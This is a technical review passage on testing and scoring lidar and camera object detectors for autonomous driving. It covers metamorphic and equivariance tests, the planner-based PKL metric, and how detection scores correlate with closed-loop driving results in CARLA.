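Most displaced boxes stay in the same lane, which suggests a way to sort the results of a metamorphic test. In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing of Deep Learning LiDAR Point Cloud Object Detectors*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) interviewed industry experts about defects and derived seven transformations from their answers. They applied these transformations to two datasets and ran about half a million tests on five lidar detection systems.

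About 48,000 tests failed under a pass rule based on IoU. Speth and colleagues then used rules under which a test fails only if a box moves into or out of the car's expected driving lane. With the rule for boxes that move out of the lane, 342 failures remained, or 0.7% of the original number, which is few enough for people to inspect by hand.

Some of the other 99% may also be harmful. The 342 cases exclude boxes that move into the lane, which could cause unnecessary braking, and an error in the next lane matters if the car wants to change lanes. A rule that only checks lanes would also work less well for a camera, because it would miss errors in distance, which are larger. At 100 metres, an error of one pixel at the box's lower edge shifts a car's estimated position by 6.7 metres along the road, while one pixel sideways shifts it by 10 centimetres. This matters less for lidar, which measures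 distance directly.

Instead of writing such rules by hand, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner determine which errors are important. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds or so, given a map and the surrounding objects. The network assigns a probability to each cell of a grid on the road. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measure how much the two predictions differ:

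PKL = Σ_t D_KL( p_t(position | true objects) ‖ p_t(position | detected objects) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if they are identical.

The score worsened when Philion and colleagues moved, resized or deleted boxes. Deleting five vehicles near the car worsened it more than deleting five distant ones, and deleting fast vehicles worsened it more than deleting slow ones. A conventional detection score differed little between these cases. False boxes worsened the score most when they were on the car's likely path. In the worst scene the researchers found for a leading detector, a false box in front of the car made a truck seem to be moving backwards, and the planner predicted that the car would stop.

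They also showed 75 scenes to online workers, each with two sets of errors that PKL and the conventional score ranked differently. In 79% of 730 responses, workers agreed with PKL about which set was more dangerous. However, comments suggested that some workers did not understand the task, and the responses were opinions about danger, not measurements of driving. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that scores of this kind are comparable only if they come from the same planner.

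The method would suit equivariance tests. A tester could map the boxes from the shifted image back to the original image's coordinates, convert both sets of boxes to positions on the road, give each set to the planner, and compare its two predictions. This would show whether a violation changes the plan, and it would need no labels.

### Detection scores and driving results

Planners make new decisions many times per second and can correct earlier ones. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a test on recorded data cannot show which errors a car would have recovered from. Finding out requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its sensors record next.

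Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran such a test with 16 lidar detectors. They took eight designs, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and had every version drive the same 36 routes in CARLA with the same planner. They then computed how closely different scores tracked the results:

| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
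|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change at the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The values omit the sign of the correlation. CARLA's driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The nuScenes Detection Score matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of IoU and adds separate penalties for errors in position, size, direction and speed.

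Ordinary detection scores did better than the two planner-based ones, which doesn't support relying on planners alone to judge a detector. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL, though. The differences between scores are also uncertain because, with 16 detectors, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95. Including half-trained versions probably also raised the correlations by widening the range of detector quality.

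Equivariance may still matter despite this result, which compares the average quality of different detectors. AP hardly changes when boxes jump by a few pixels, but the pipeline would have been sensitive to such jumps because it computes an object's speed from its last two positions. At 20 updates per second, a false movement of 10 centimetres changes the estimated speed by up to 2 m/s. Nobody measured this effect separately.

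For complete driving systems that plan from camera or other sensor data, the correlation between results on recorded data and closed-loop results seems weaker. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found even lower correlations than earlier studies had reported.

### From a violated relation to a driving outcome

No published study appears to have traced an equivariance error under translation, mirroring or rescaling through to a driving outcome. Manfredi and Wang measured AP. Zhao and colleagues say that driving needs high equivariance in corner cases as well as on average, but they tested detectors on everyday photographs. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* examines how displaced detections affect the predicted paths of other vehicles, but the displacements come from subtle disturbances of lidar data.

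*Check Your Blind Spots* comes closest to testing how box errors under rescaling affect driving. It compares ways of feeding the camera image to YOLOv8s in a simulation where the car brakes based on the detector's boxes. Over 155 routes with three runs each, a method that chooses where in the image to run the detector missed significantly fewer necessary braking episodes than pipelines with small inputs of 320 and 512 pixels. This shows that the size of objects at the network's input can affect braking, but not whether the boxes violated the rescaling relation or how much any violation contributed.

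The missing experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could drive the same simulated routes twice. In the second run, every camera image would be shifted by a few pixels before detection, and the boxes would be moved back afterwards. The scene, planner and vehicle would stay the same, so systematic differences in braking would come from the detector's response to the shift. Repeated runs without a shift would show how much the results vary by chance.

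Shifts are the natural first test because every steering movement, bump and change in the gap to the car ahead moves objects across the prediction grid. Small changes in size are just as common, so rescaling by factors near 1 imitates what happens between nearby frames. Halving the image imitates a doubling of the distance, which takes five seconds if a car 50 metres ahead pulls away at 10 m/s. That test is better for finding the distance at which the detector starts to lose objects than for checking whether its boxes jump.

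Yang and Patras's results suggest that a large mirror error is a sign that the prediction on the original image may be wrong. A mirror error can't by itself make a box jump from one frame to the next, because a camera on the road never records a scene and then its mirror image.
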